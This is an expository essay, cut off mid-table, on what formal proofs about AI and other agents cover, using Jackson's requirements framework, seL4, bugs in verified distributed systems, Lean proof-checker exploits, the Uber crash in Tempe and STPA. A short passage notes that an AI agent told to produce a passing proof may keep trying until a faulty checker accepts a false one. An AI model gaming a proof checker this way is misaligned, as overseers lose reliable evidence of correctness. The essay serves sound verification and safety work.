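# Specifying agent systems together with their environment, users and organisation

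## What a proof about an agent covers

An agent is a program that chooses its own actions towards a goal, through software tools or physical equipment. Some agents steer satellites or cars, while others, built on large language models, answer customers, edit files and change databases. Agents depend on data that people have entered. People also read the agents' output on a screen and approve or correct their actions, and an organisation decides what the agents are for. An agent system is the agent together with its tools, surroundings, interface, users and organisation. Developers who fear that an agent could do serious harm sometimes prove mathematically that it follows its specification, a precise statement of what it must do. Even a flawless proof does not rule out harm, because it covers only the agent and not the rest of the system, on which the harm also depends.

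*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) describes formal verification as assessing whether a formal description of a system satisfies a specification written in logic. Model checking, a common technique, automatically searches every possible execution of a model for violations of a stated property. A slower variant searches the executions of the actual program, so the result does not depend on a model matching the code.

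They applied these techniques to agents for search and rescue, satellites and adaptive cruise control. They checked the property □B¬bad, which means that at every future moment the agent believes that nothing bad happens (B stands for the agent's beliefs). The more obvious safety property is □¬bad, which means that at every future moment nothing bad happens. When a belief is false, the first property can hold while the second fails. For example, a cruise-control agent whose radar has misjudged the gap ahead can satisfy □B¬bad while the car runs into the one in front.

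Proving □¬bad requires a model of the real world, and any such model rests on simplifications that its users, and perhaps even its makers, cannot see. Dennis and colleagues therefore chose to give the agent every combination of inputs it could receive, prove what it would choose in each case, and add assumptions about the world afterwards as separate logical statements. They acknowledge that the resulting guarantees are "about the autonomous system's decisions, not about its external effects".

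Engineers distinguish verification from validation. NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation*, part of its systems engineering handbook, defines verification as showing that a product complies with its requirements, one "shall" statement at a time. Validation means showing that the product achieves its intended purpose in its intended environment, and NASA wants this done under realistic conditions with typical users in mind. Course slides from UC Irvine, which draw on a 1984 article by the software engineer Barry Boehm, summarise the two as the questions "Am I building the product right?" and "Am I building the right product?" A proof is one way to verify a system, alongside tests and inspections. It cannot validate the system, because validation includes checking whether the specification and its assumptions match the world and what people need, and a proof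 takes both as given.

### Requirements, specifications and assumptions

In the 1990s, the software researchers Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave worked out how a statement about a program connects to a statement about the world. Looking back on their joint work, Zave writes that for requirements the environment is not the most important thing, "it is the only thing". Jackson's *The meaning of requirements* (1997) gives the fullest short account.

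Jackson starts by dividing the world into the machine and the environment. The machine is the computer running the software to be written. The environment is the part of the world that the machine interacts with and where people will judge its effects. It includes people as well as equipment. For a lift controller, it means the shaft, motor, doors, buttons and passengers.

A machine and its environment can affect each other only through events and states they share. In a lift system, switching on the motor is a shared event that the machine controls. The state of the sensor that detects the car at floor 2 is also shared, but the environment controls it. A passenger giving up waiting and walking off is an event in the environment alone.

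With this division in place Jackson can separate three kinds of statement:

- A requirement, R, is a condition in the environment that the customer wants the machine to bring about.
- An environment assumption, E, is a condition in the environment that holds whatever the machine does.
- A specification, S, is a condition that the machine must bring about, stated only in terms of shared events and states.

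R and S express wishes and E expresses a supposed fact. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a page for a software course that still teaches the framework, describes a statement of the factual kind as one about the world "without or in spite of the machine". The three statements fit together like this:

E, S ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means that the right side follows logically from the left. If the machine satisfies S and the environment is as E describes it, then R holds. Jackson requires R to follow from E and S with no further knowledge of the environment. If a reader needs another fact to derive R, that fact is an unstated assumption.

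### The lift

Jackson's own example shows the derivation at work. The requirement is that the car should rise to a certain floor and stop there. The machine cannot sense the car's position or speed directly. It has a motor switch, a polarity setting and a sensor at each floor. Four properties of the environment make up for this:

- When the motor goes on with its polarity set upwards, the car starts to rise within 0.2 seconds.
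- The car can move only vertically in the shaft, from one floor to the next.
- The up-sensor at a floor is on whenever the car is between 8.25 inches below that floor and 0.25 inch above it.
- When the motor goes off while it is raising the car, the car rises a further 8 inches and halts.

The specification is then short. The machine sets the polarity upwards, switches the motor on, waits for the up-sensor at the chosen floor to come on, and switches the motor off. By the first two properties, the car starts to rise and can only move up the shaft. By the third, the sensor comes on when the car is 8.25 inches short of the floor. By the fourth, the car travels 8 more inches, so it stops a quarter of an inch below the floor.

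That last step assumes that the machine reacts instantly, which no machine does. Jackson asks that a specification reduce to rules of two forms: whenever some condition is true, either cause an event within time t or do not permit an event. To find the largest acceptable t, suppose passengers will accept a stop within a quarter of an inch of the floor, above or below. The motor must then go off within the first half inch of travel after the sensor comes on. If the car rises at 40 inches (about a metre) a second, the machine has an eightieth of a second to react. But the car's speed is not among the four properties, and the strictness of ⊢ reveals that a derivation allowing for a real computer needs it as a fifth.

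If the brake wears so that the car halts 11 inches after the motor goes off instead of 8, the car stops 2.75 inches above the floor and somebody trips. The software still satisfies S, and any proof that it does remains correct. More work on that proof would never find the fault, because the fault is in E. The textbook case from aviation is the airliner that overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993. A false assumption does not guarantee an accident, since the car might stop level for some other reason, but there are no longer grounds for expecting it to.

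Jackson's real example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which a misleading control panel helped cause. An indicator showed operators that a valve was shut when it was open. The indicator detected whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that worked the valve. Current and valve position normally correspond, and whoever built the panel treated the current as if it were the valve position.

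The assumptions in E also have to describe the environment as it will be once the machine is in use, because installing the machine changes that environment. This matters most for assumptions about people. Jackson lists human habits and skills among the things whose changes are notoriously hard to predict. A clerk who reads every form carefully today may read less carefully once a computer checks the forms first. If the system relies on the clerk's careful reading, installing it can make that assumption false.

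### An agent that deletes records

The same analysis works for software agents. In an invented example, a company uses an agent to delete old customer records. The agent's specification and the assumptions around it are as follows.

- **R:** the company never permanently loses a record that it still needs.
- **S:** the agent deletes a record only if the record carries an "expired" flag and a person has approved the deletion.
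- **E1:** the flag is right.
- **E2:** the approval screen shows what the agent will delete.
- **E3:** the approver rejects wrong deletions.
- **E4:** the organisation enters legal holds on time and can restore backups. (A legal hold is an instruction to keep records that a lawsuit or an investigation may call for.)

The agent shares three things with its environment: it can read the flag, receive an approval and issue the command to delete. Whether anybody still needs a record depends on customers, courts and accountants, and the agent has no access to that fact, so S cannot mention need. S is a prohibition of Jackson's second form: whenever a record lacks the flag or the approval, the agent must not issue the command. An agent that never deletes anything would satisfy S, so a company with a duty to erase old data would want a second clause. Suppose that a small piece of ordinary code between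 the agent and the database enforces S, whether a language model or a conventional program picks the records, and that somebody has proved this code correct.

There are three ways to get from that to R. If the flag is right and legal holds arrive on time, the company needs none of the flagged records, so the agent deletes nothing it should keep. If the screen shows what the agent will delete and the approver rejects wrong deletions, the same is true even when some flags are wrong. If the company can restore its backups and somebody notices a wrong deletion in time, the loss need not be permanent.

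In theory, any one of the routes would be enough, but a single legal hold that reaches the system a week late can defeat all three, even though the agent satisfies S throughout. The record keeps its flag. The approver sees an expired record with no hold on it and has no reason to object. Nobody misses the record until a court asks for it, and by then the company may have overwritten the backup.

R also covers records destroyed by something other than the agent, such as a fire in the server room or another program with access to the database. Only the backups protect against these losses, since S, E1, E2 and E3 don't address them, so the second half of E4 matters more than it first appears to.

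People who verify agents have long asked the question behind E2, E3 and E4. In the foreword to *Specification and Verification of Multi-agent Systems* (2010), edited by Mehdi Dastani, Koen Hindriks and John-Jules Meyer, Wiebe van der Hoek asked what one must require of the human users, the organisation that the agents represent and the environment as a whole if the system is to behave as it should. He then asked, supposing one could specify this, "how do we check this?" Most of the chapters deal with proving properties of agent programs and of the messages between them. One chapter argues that formal verification is not enough on its own to give assurance about agent systems.

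### The trusted base

R depends on E1 to E4 as well as S. The proof of S also depends on assumptions, because it is about code, while the records are deleted by a running computer. The trusted base is everything that the proof does not cover but that must be correct for the proof to hold of the running system.

The best-documented example is seL4, an operating-system kernel, which is the core program that controls what other programs may do with the processor and memory. Its developers have proved that its code behaves exactly as specified, and on some processors the proof extends to the machine code. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what they still take on trust. About 340 lines of hand-written assembly code on one family of processors must be correct, as must about 1,200 lines that start the kernel. The hardware must work as the formal model predicts. Devices that can write to memory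 without going through the processor must be absent or behave correctly. The program that checks the proof must have checked it properly, though the developers consider this by far the smallest concern. The compiler is no longer on the list for processors where another tool verifies its output, so further work can reduce what must be trusted. But some assumptions about the physical world always remain, the developers write, and people have to validate them by other means.

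The seL4 kernel's record is good evidence for both points. The project reports no functional correctness defects in about 10,000 lines of verified code in more than 15 years, while small defects have been found in every class of unverified code in the kernel. The developers still test the verified code to check that the specification matches what they intended.

Such a list usually contains hardware and compilers, but it can also include things outside computing. *Dependability Arguments with Trusted Bases* (Eunsuk Kang and Daniel Jackson, 2010) uses "trusted base" instead of the older "trusted computing base" so that the term can cover human operators, business processes and the physical world. It defines the trusted base for a requirement as all the parts responsible for establishing that requirement, however the other parts behave. This definition includes the proved components. The narrower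 sense, which excludes them, is more useful for judging a proof because it picks out what is left to check. In the deletion example, the trusted base for S contains the compiler, the operating system and the database. The trusted base for R also contains the approval screen, the approver, whoever sets the flags, the staff who enter legal holds and the people who look after the backups.

Kang and Jackson also show how a change of design can take something out of the trusted base, using the example of copying a file from one computer to another. In the simplest design, the copy is right only if both file systems, both transfer programs and the network all work. In a second design, the sending program computes a hash of the file, a short code that in practice changes if the contents change, and sends it with the file. The receiving program writes the file to disk, reads it back, computes the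 hash again and compares the two. The network no longer has to be trusted, because the comparison will expose any corruption it introduces. However, this design guarantees only that either the copy is right or the receiver reports a failure.

When Kang and Jackson analysed the argument formally, they found that it still depends on the sender's file system, although it appears to depend on neither file system. If the sender's file system misreads the file at the outset, the sender computes a hash of the wrong contents, and the two hashes still match. They remark that an argument is only as strong as its weakest premise, and a careful reader could easily have missed the premise that the sender's file system reads the file correctly.

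### Dijkstra's firewall

Edsger Dijkstra, one of the founders of the mathematical study of programming, thought it best to keep proofs about programs separate from questions like those about approvers and legal holds. He made his case in a debate in *Communications of the ACM*, which Denning (1989) introduced as the magazine's editor in *Teaching Computing Science*. Dijkstra called a formal specification a "logical firewall" between two concerns. The "pleasantness problem" is whether a machine that meets the specification is one we would like to have, and the "correctness problem" is how to design a machine that meets it. He separated them because they call for different techniques: psychology and experiment for the first, and symbol manipulation for the second.

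Proving a program against its specification is useful because it gives the programmer a task with a definite end. seL4, an operating system kernel proved to meet its specification, shows what this can achieve. The specification, S, serves a similar purpose in Michael Jackson's work. He wrote in 1997 that it lets programmers reason about their software without mentioning the environment or the customer's requirement.

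Several of Dijkstra's critics in the 1989 debate accepted the value of proof but doubted that it addressed the main difficulty. Maarten van Emden, a researcher in logic programming, said that specifying all programs formally and proving them correct would remove only "the minor part" of the trouble with software. The larger part, in his view, is that people do not know precisely what they want. Terry Winograd, an early artificial intelligence researcher, objected that Dijkstra's scheme assumes someone else has already done the hard work of writing an appropriate specification. David Parnas, a software engineer, pointed out that only testing can show that a component fails to conform to its mathematical model.

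Michael Jackson replied two decades later, in *Engineering and Software Engineering* (2010), arguing that the firewall fails even for pure mathematics. Nobody could write a program to print the first thousand prime numbers without knowing what a prime number is, so the specification relies on knowledge that it does not contain. This is the weaker half of his reply, because Dijkstra could grant that programmers need to know some arithmetic and still keep his firewall.

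The other half concerns systems that act on the physical world. Jackson says the parts of such software interact through the world as well as inside the computer, and things outside the computer behave like variables that several programs share. He calls a specification that cleanly separates the software's behaviour from the world's "simply impossible". He had also come to object to the word "environment", which he had used freely in 1997, because it suggests a background, like temperature and humidity, that the software can ignore unless something goes badly wrong.

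The deletion example supports his point about the interaction. Suppose the company's backup program keeps each copy for thirty days and never exchanges messages with the agent. If the agent deletes the wrong record today, the backup program will make the loss permanent a month later by discarding the last copy. Both programs may satisfy their specifications, but whether R holds depends on how long people take to notice the mistake, which neither specification covers.

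"Simply impossible" still seems too strong. One can state and prove S for the deletion agent without mentioning backups. The firewall's mistake is to treat everything beyond S as a single problem of pleasantness. Jackson's example of a system whose product lies outside the computer is a radiotherapy machine, and whether patients receive the prescribed dose is not a matter of taste. Proof can help answer that question alongside experiment. Once somebody has written E down, deriving R from E and S is symbol manipulation of exactly the kind Dijkstra wanted, and it can expose a gap like the missing speed of the lift. Observation is then needed only to find out whether each assumption is true, such as whether the approver really does reject wrong deletions, and whether R is what people want.

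## Finding what an existing proof leaves out

Saying that an agent has been verified is shorthand for a claim with four parts: the property, the model or program that has it, the assumptions under which it does, and whatever connects that model or program to the system people use. Writing out all four is the quickest way to see what a proof leaves out.

One example is lean-zip, a file-compression program that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean, a programming language that also supports computer-checked proofs. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing the result gives back the original. The property is this round trip, the theorem is about two functions written in Lean, and the stated assumption is the size limit. Lean's compiler and runtime connect those functions to the running program. The runtime is unverified C++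 code that manages memory for every Lean program.

Writing the claim out this way shows where to look for faults. The theorem covers files that lean-zip itself compressed, not files that an attacker has put together by hand. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an AI agent's attack on the program using fuzzers, tools that feed software huge numbers of malformed inputs. After 105 million runs, the agent had found no memory errors in the verified code, but it had found two faults elsewhere. One was in the code that unpacks archives, which nobody had verified. That code exhausts the computer's memory and crashes when given a 156-byte file whose header gives the size of its contents as several exabytes.

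The other fault was in the Lean runtime, which reserves n + 24 bytes of memory to store n bytes. The sum wraps around to 0 after 2⁶⁴ − 1, so if n is that maximum, the runtime reserves only 23 bytes. The program then tries to read up to n bytes into them. Every version of Lean up to that time had this fault, and no proof about lean-zip could have revealed it.

Developers have some choice in how they connect a proof to the code that runs, so users of two programs proved in the same language may have to trust different tools. SampCert, a library that adds random noise to statistics so that they do not expose individuals, also has its proofs in Lean. But according to a presentation from Lean (2026), a purpose-built tool extracts the code that runs, so SampCert's users have to trust that tool instead of the Lean compiler.

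### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

The best evidence on where verified software fails is *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017). In a distributed system, several servers hold copies of the same data so that the service survives if one crashes. The servers keep the copies consistent by following a set of rules called a protocol, which programmers find notoriously hard to get right. The study covered three systems whose developers had proved their implementations correct. IronFleet and Verdi make a group of servers behave like a single one. Chapar stores data under a weaker guarantee, that nobody sees an effect without being able to see its cause.

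Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months, looking for protocol bugs in particular. They read the code and specifications, disrupted the network and the disk while the servers ran, and checked whether bugs from one system, or from unverified systems, also existed in the others. They found 16 bugs, none of them in a protocol. Two were in specifications, three were in verification tools, and eleven were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the operating system by sending messages and handling files.

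Of the eleven shim bugs, five involved communication, three involved the disk and three involved limits on resources such as memory. Nine could make a server crash or hang, which is serious in systems meant to keep running. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no shim bugs. The faulty parts were typically a few hundred lines long, a tiny fraction of a trusted base that also includes the operating system and the verifier.

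One of the shim bugs could make Verdi lose data. A Verdi server writes each operation to a log on its disk. After every 1,000 events it saves a snapshot of its whole state and empties the log, so the log only holds events since the last snapshot. The safe order is to write the new snapshot, delete the old one and then empty the log, but Verdi deleted the old snapshot before the new one was safely on the disk. If the server crashed between those two steps, it restarted with a log of recent operations and no record of anything earlier. The proof of Verdi's verified part assumed that stored data would not be lost.

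A bug in IronFleet's tools could make any program pass verification, even one that asserted a falsehood. A build tool called NuBuild ran the verifier on each file and read its output. The verifier called a separate program, the prover, to do the logical work. If the prover crashed, the verifier printed its usual line giving the number of errors found, which was zero, followed by a second line reporting the crash. NuBuild read only the first line, so it built the program as if the proof had succeeded.

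The copy of the prover that came with IronFleet was built for 64-bit machines but packaged with 32-bit libraries, so it crashed whenever it ran. A developer who installed the package could have seen every file pass even though the prover had examined none of them. The fix was to look for the crash message first.

IronFleet also had a disputed bug in its specification. Networks sometimes deliver a message twice, so a server that receives the same "add one to the counter" request twice should add one only once. IronFleet's code did this correctly, but its specification did not require it. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch this safeguard off, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not count it as a bug, since their definition of correctness did not include the safeguard. They added a comment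 to the code to say so. A programmer who builds on IronFleet and expects each request to take effect only once still needs to know that the proof does not cover this.

The deletion agent has the same gap. Suppose an approver mistakenly approves a record's deletion, notices after the agent has deleted it, and has the record restored from a backup with its "expired" flag still set. If the network delivers the approval a second time, the agent may delete the record again. S permits this because the record carries the flag and a person has approved its deletion. S needs a further clause stating that each approval permits only one deletion.

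### Testing what the proof assumes

Fonseca and colleagues used what they had learned to build PK, a set of tests for the parts around the verified code rather than the code itself. For the shim layer, PK runs small test programs directly against the shim, without the verified part, and checks that messages and logs come through intact. Meanwhile, another tool duplicates and reorders messages, cuts disk writes short and returns spurious errors, all of which the operating system is allowed to do. A timeout detects servers that hang.

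To test a specification, PK deliberately damages the program and reruns the proof. If a program with a safeguard removed still passes, the specification does not require that safeguard. The changes are random, and rediscovering the gap in IronFleet took between 18 and about 8,000 attempts on average, depending on the function. To test a verification tool, PK gives it programs that should fail verification and checks that they do.

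PK detects 13 of the 16 bugs. It misses a check in one of Chapar's client programs that could never fail, because the program had already established the condition being tested. It also misses a fault that made an interrupted verification run report success, and a crash in Verdi when one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind. This result is weak evidence of how many new bugs PK would find elsewhere, since its makers knew about these 16 when they built it. The choice of where to test does carry over to other systems.

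The Verdi crash involved code from the verified part of the system. A function that Verdi's developers had proved correct called itself once for every missing request, and eventually it used up the memory set aside for such calls. The function would have returned the right answer on a machine with unlimited memory, which was the only case the proof covered. So "no bugs in the verified code" means only that the code didn't violate the properties the developers had proved.

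Even with that qualification, the study is good news for verification. Fonseca and colleagues also sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing totals, because the unverified systems are far larger and have many more users, but they think verification made the protocols more reliable. They attribute this to redundancy, since a mistake in verified code survives only if a second mistake, in the specification or the verifier, hides it.

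A perfect proof of every protocol would have removed only 12 of the 555 bugs in the same sample. Of the 555, 390 were in storage and management tools.

### When the checker is wrong

The study found tool bugs around the verifiers, but Fonseca and colleagues had left the part that reasons about proofs outside its scope. People usually trust that part because it is small. In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Kleppmann (2025) argued that it matters little if an AI writes nonsense proofs, because getting an invalid one past the checker is "virtually impossible".

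In July 2026 somebody published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. Lean's kernel, the core program that checks each proof, accepted it, and so did an independent checker. A notice from the security site Openwall (2026) traces the false proof to a bug in the kernel. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presented another false proof that Lean marked as correct. The bug behind it affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

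These exploits took ingenuity, and somebody proving a theorem in good faith is unlikely to stumble on one. The risk is greater when whoever writes the proof has something to gain from getting a false one accepted, or keeps trying until the checker accepts one, as an AI agent told to produce a passing proof does. The version of the checker therefore belongs in the trusted base, and a proof made with a faulty version needs checking again with a repaired one.

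### Valid proofs of the wrong thing

Even a perfect proof checker establishes only that a conclusion follows from its premises. Kleppmann expects that as AI takes over proving, the hard part will become writing the right specification. There is now some evidence of how often people write the wrong one.

Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited CLEVER in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*. CLEVER is a collection of 161 small programming problems for testing AI systems, each with a description in English and a specification that a person wrote in Lean. Agents built on three language models worked through the collection. The audit found errors in 80 of the 161 specifications, most often mistakes in translating the description into logic, and CLEVER's authors reviewed and accepted every finding. One specification is supposed to describe the median of a list, but for lists of even length it describes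 the average of the smallest and largest numbers. For 1, 2, 3 and 10, it requires 5.5, although the median is 2.5. Another specification is so weak that an empty output satisfies it.

Some of the faulty specifications were impossible to satisfy, which attempting a proof revealed, but many could be satisfied. Sosso and colleagues report that the three sets of agents wrote programs and proved them correct against 34, 33 and 24 of the faulty specifications. Proving exposed only about half of the errors. Agents exposed most of them by writing their own specifications from the English descriptions and then trying to prove these equivalent to the originals. When a proof failed, the agent had to explain the difference, which often revealed a mistake in the original.

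CLEVER's problems are exercises, and a specification for a real product would presumably get more scrutiny, so the share of all specifications that are wrong is probably below half. But CLEVER's specifications cover simple functions, such as finding a median, and everyone agrees on what those functions should do. It is much harder to define "a record that the company still needs".

The premises can also be wrong about the world. In *Algebraic World Model* (Pan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent plays unfamiliar video games, works out the rules by experiment, writes them down in Lean and proves theorems about them. On two game levels, the researchers set the budget for moves just too low to win. In all six of its runs, the agent gave a valid proof that winning was impossible. In two of those runs, however, it overestimated the smallest budget that would allow a win, giving 20 instead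 of 19 on one level and 47 instead of 36 on the other. Both times, its rules left out moves that the game allows. On the first level, for instance, it had not discovered that a block can collect fuel by growing over it.

Pan and colleagues then planted errors deliberately to see which ones their checking would catch.

| Planted error | Caught |
|---|---|
| Invalid proof | 12 of 12 |
| Mismatch between the model in Lean and its Python version | 3 of 3 |
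| Reversed bound | 3 of 3 |
| Theorem true only because nothing meets its conditions | 6 of 6 |
| Wrong rule in the model | 0 of 18 |
| Wrong goal, or wrong version of the model | 0 of 6 |

Lean accepts the six empty theorems, but a separate audit of the theorem statements caught them. The zeros are expected, and a better proof checker would also score zero, because checking a proof doesn't involve examining the game.

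Going back to the game with a list of the proof's assumptions did help. The researchers gave an AI agent a model with one wrong rule and a valid proof based on it, and asked it to find a move for which the model's prediction was false. On the first level, the agent succeeded in 16 of 42 runs without further help, 29 when it also had a list of the rules the proof used, and 30 when it was told which rule was wrong. The second level was harder, and the agent succeeded in 1, 3 and 5 of 21 runs under the same three conditions. A list of assumptions can help people decide where to look, but they may still have to search a lot to find the false one.

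### Verifying choices and leaving out the world

If proofs cannot reveal that a model of the world is wrong, one response is to do without the model. Dennis and colleagues take this position. Their cruise-control agent could satisfy its specification while the car hit the one in front. They argue that the most important thing to show about an autonomous system is that it never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe.

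This method checks the agent's choices before adding assumptions about the world, so none of the 18 wrong rules that Pan and colleagues planted could have invalidated the result of that check. If engineers learn something new about the environment, they need to revise only the assumptions. Where several agents work together, engineers can check each one separately. The method also suits the question of whether software that replaces a pilot or driver would decide as a person would with the same information. Its drawback is that it has to search a very large number of combinations.

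Somebody else must then show that the agent's beliefs are true and that its actions have the effects it expects. This division of labour makes sense, but it fails if nobody does the other work, or if the person who signs off the system is told that it is "safe" when the proof shows only that the agent "never chooses what it believes to be unsafe".

The method also requires that we can inspect the agent's beliefs. The agents that Dennis and colleagues study store their beliefs and goals as explicit items in a program. A language model has no such list, so for an agent built on one, the method applies most naturally to any conventional code between the model and its tools, such as the code that enforces S in the deletion example. In that code, the only equivalents of beliefs are that a flag is present and that an approval has arrived.

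### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), documents second by second how the software, the operator and the company each relied on a false assumption. That record makes the crash a useful example here, even though nobody had formally verified the vehicle and so no proof failed.

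The sensors worked, and first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 350 feet (107 metres) away. The problem was how the software interpreted the sensor data.

| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
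| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software predicted where an object would go from its type and its previous positions. Whenever the type changed, it discarded the previous positions. The software therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, each either standing still or travelling along a lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and the NTSB found that its design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Yet Uber knew that people crossed this way. It trained its operators to watch for them, and operators told investigators that they met them routinely.

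Another design decision took effect 1.2 seconds before the impact, when the software finally predicted a collision. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently and unnecessarily, so in an emergency the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when that second began, and the car travelled about 60 feet (18 metres) during the delay. Afterwards, if braking within set limits could no longer prevent a collision, the software was designed to sound an alert and slow the car gradually, without braking hard to reduce the force of the impact. Uber had also arranged for the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo, the car's manufacturer, later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, assuming perfect sensors. Volvo's system avoided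 her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

Dennis and colleagues' method would have exposed one of these design faults and missed the other. For more than four seconds the software steered sensibly given its predictions, so a proof about its choices could have succeeded even while the car headed straight for the woman. But an attempt to prove that the car brakes hard whenever it predicts a collision would have failed at once, because of the one-second delay. Uber had chosen the delay deliberately, so its engineers would have learned nothing new from this failure, though an outside assessor might have learned a good deal.

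The delay made sense only if the operator was watching the road. She was streaming a television show on her phone, and she spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving looking down. She looked down again 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but also called long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. She had completed that route 73 times before with the software driving.

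Uber could have found out whether its operators were watching. Each car had a camera pointing at the driver's seat, but managers seldom looked at the recordings unless somebody had reported a problem. They still caught 18 operators breaking the rule against phones in the eleven months up to February 2018. In autumn 2017 Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. It had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing. The NTSB listed the company's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing causes, along with weak oversight by the state of Arizona and the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did.

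So the software depended on the operator, and the company had dropped most of the measures that might have kept the operator attentive. Uber changed all three after the crash. The software now keeps an object's previous positions, allows for people crossing anywhere and brakes without the delay. A second person sits in the car, a camera sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds, and a new safety department oversees the testing. In Uber's own simulation, the revised software began to brake more than four seconds before the point of impact and avoided the collision.

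### A checklist for reading a claim

These questions apply to any claim that somebody has verified an agent. The answers given are for the deletion agent.

1. What is the property, in plain words, and what harm does it still permit? S permits the agent to delete a record whose legal hold nobody has entered yet.
2. Is the property about the world, or only about what the agent receives and believes? S is about a flag and an approval. It does not mention whether anyone needs the record.
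3. What did the provers examine: a model, the source code or the machine code? Is it the version now in use? Here it was the source code of the part that enforces S, so any later change to that code calls for a new proof.
4. Which assumptions does the conclusion rest on, and who has compared each of them with the world? R rests on E1 to E4, and so far nobody has tested any of them.
5. What joins the proved code to everything else, and how does it behave when messages arrive twice, writes fail or memory runs out? The code that receives approvals and passes commands to the database needs these tests first.
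6. Does the verifier reject a false statement, on the machine and in the version that produced the proof? The company can plant one and see.
7. Does the specification reject a broken agent? If the proof still passes after somebody removes the check for approval, then it was not a proof of S.
8. Who has to step in when the agent gets something wrong, and what record shows that they do? The approver does, and the company has no figures for how many wrong deletions approvers catch.

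## Deciding which people, machines and organisations to include

The case for the deletion agent depends on four assumptions about its surroundings, E1 to E4. They cover the expiry flag, the approval screen, the approver, legal holds and backups, but not the manager who decides how many requests an approver handles in a day or the company that supplies the language model. Nothing so far shows that this list is complete. If we add people and machines as they come to mind, what we include depends on luck, and there is no obvious point at which to stop.

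A more orderly way is to start from the outcomes that people want to avoid and work back to whatever could cause them. Safety engineers do this for aircraft and cars using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains how to apply it.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Traditional safety analysis divides a system into components, estimates how often each one fails and combines the estimates. The approach suits equipment whose parts fail independently, but it can't identify accidents in which every part works as its designers intended.

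Leveson and Thomas give the Mars Polar Lander spacecraft as one example. Its software had to switch off the descent engines when sensors on the legs detected touchdown. These sensors were very sensitive, and unfolding the legs also made them produce false signals. This was expected, but the software's requirements didn't include it. The software treated the false signals as a landing and switched off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

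In a less damaging case, rental cars brought Washington state's car ferries to a standstill. The rental company had fitted them with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. Every car on a ferry moves with its engine off, so the devices disabled the rental cars, which blocked the way until tow trucks arrived.

STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), the accident model behind STPA, treats safety as a control problem. A controller has to keep the system within limits, such as a minimum distance between aircraft, and accidents happen when that control is inadequate. Control can be inadequate because a part breaks, an instruction arrives late, or a controller is wrong about what the system is doing. A controller can be a program, a pilot or a regulator, so people and organisations belong in the same analysis as machines.

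Including people in the system can change the diagnosis of a fault. At the University of Graz, the pedals in a flight simulator kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted in real aircraft. The simulator did not reproduce the small dip of the nose as an aircraft comes to a stop, and without that cue pilots braked harder and for longer. The best repair was therefore to the software, although an engineer who looked only at the pedals might have ordered stronger ones.

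### From losses to constraints

STPA begins with losses, which are anything stakeholders are unwilling to lose. For the deletion agent, the obvious loss is that the company permanently loses a record it still needs (L1). Asking what customers value adds a second loss, the misuse of personal data that the company should already have erased (L2). S only forbids deletions, so it does not prevent L2.

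Next come the hazards, the states of the system that lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. The designers of a nuclear plant cannot control the wind that might carry radioactive material towards a city, but they can control whether the plant releases any. The deletion agent has two hazards:

- **H1:** the database no longer holds a record that the company still needs.
- **H2:** the database holds a record after the date by which the company must erase it.

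H1 does not always cause L1, because a backup may survive. "The approver is distracted" would be a poor choice of hazard, because it is one cause among many and would narrow the search too early. *Requirement Generation for Highly Integrated Aircraft Systems Through STPA* (Scarinci, Quilici and colleagues, 2019) describes a pilot project at the aircraft maker Embraer that followed this advice. For an airliner's air supply system, the team listed "High/Low Air Pressure" without mentioning the cabin, because pressure in the ducts matters too. They also included maintenance staff and passengers, who designers often assume will behave as expected.

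Negating a hazard gives a constraint. For H1, the constraint is that the database must keep every record the company still needs. A further constraint requires that, if a record is wrongly deleted anyway, somebody notices the deletion and restores the record before the last backup expires.

The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what directs each part of the system and what feedback they receive. An arrow in the diagram means only that somebody can give an instruction, and the analyst does not assume that anybody will obey it. The deletion agent's control structure looks like this in table form:

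| Controller | What it decides | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|
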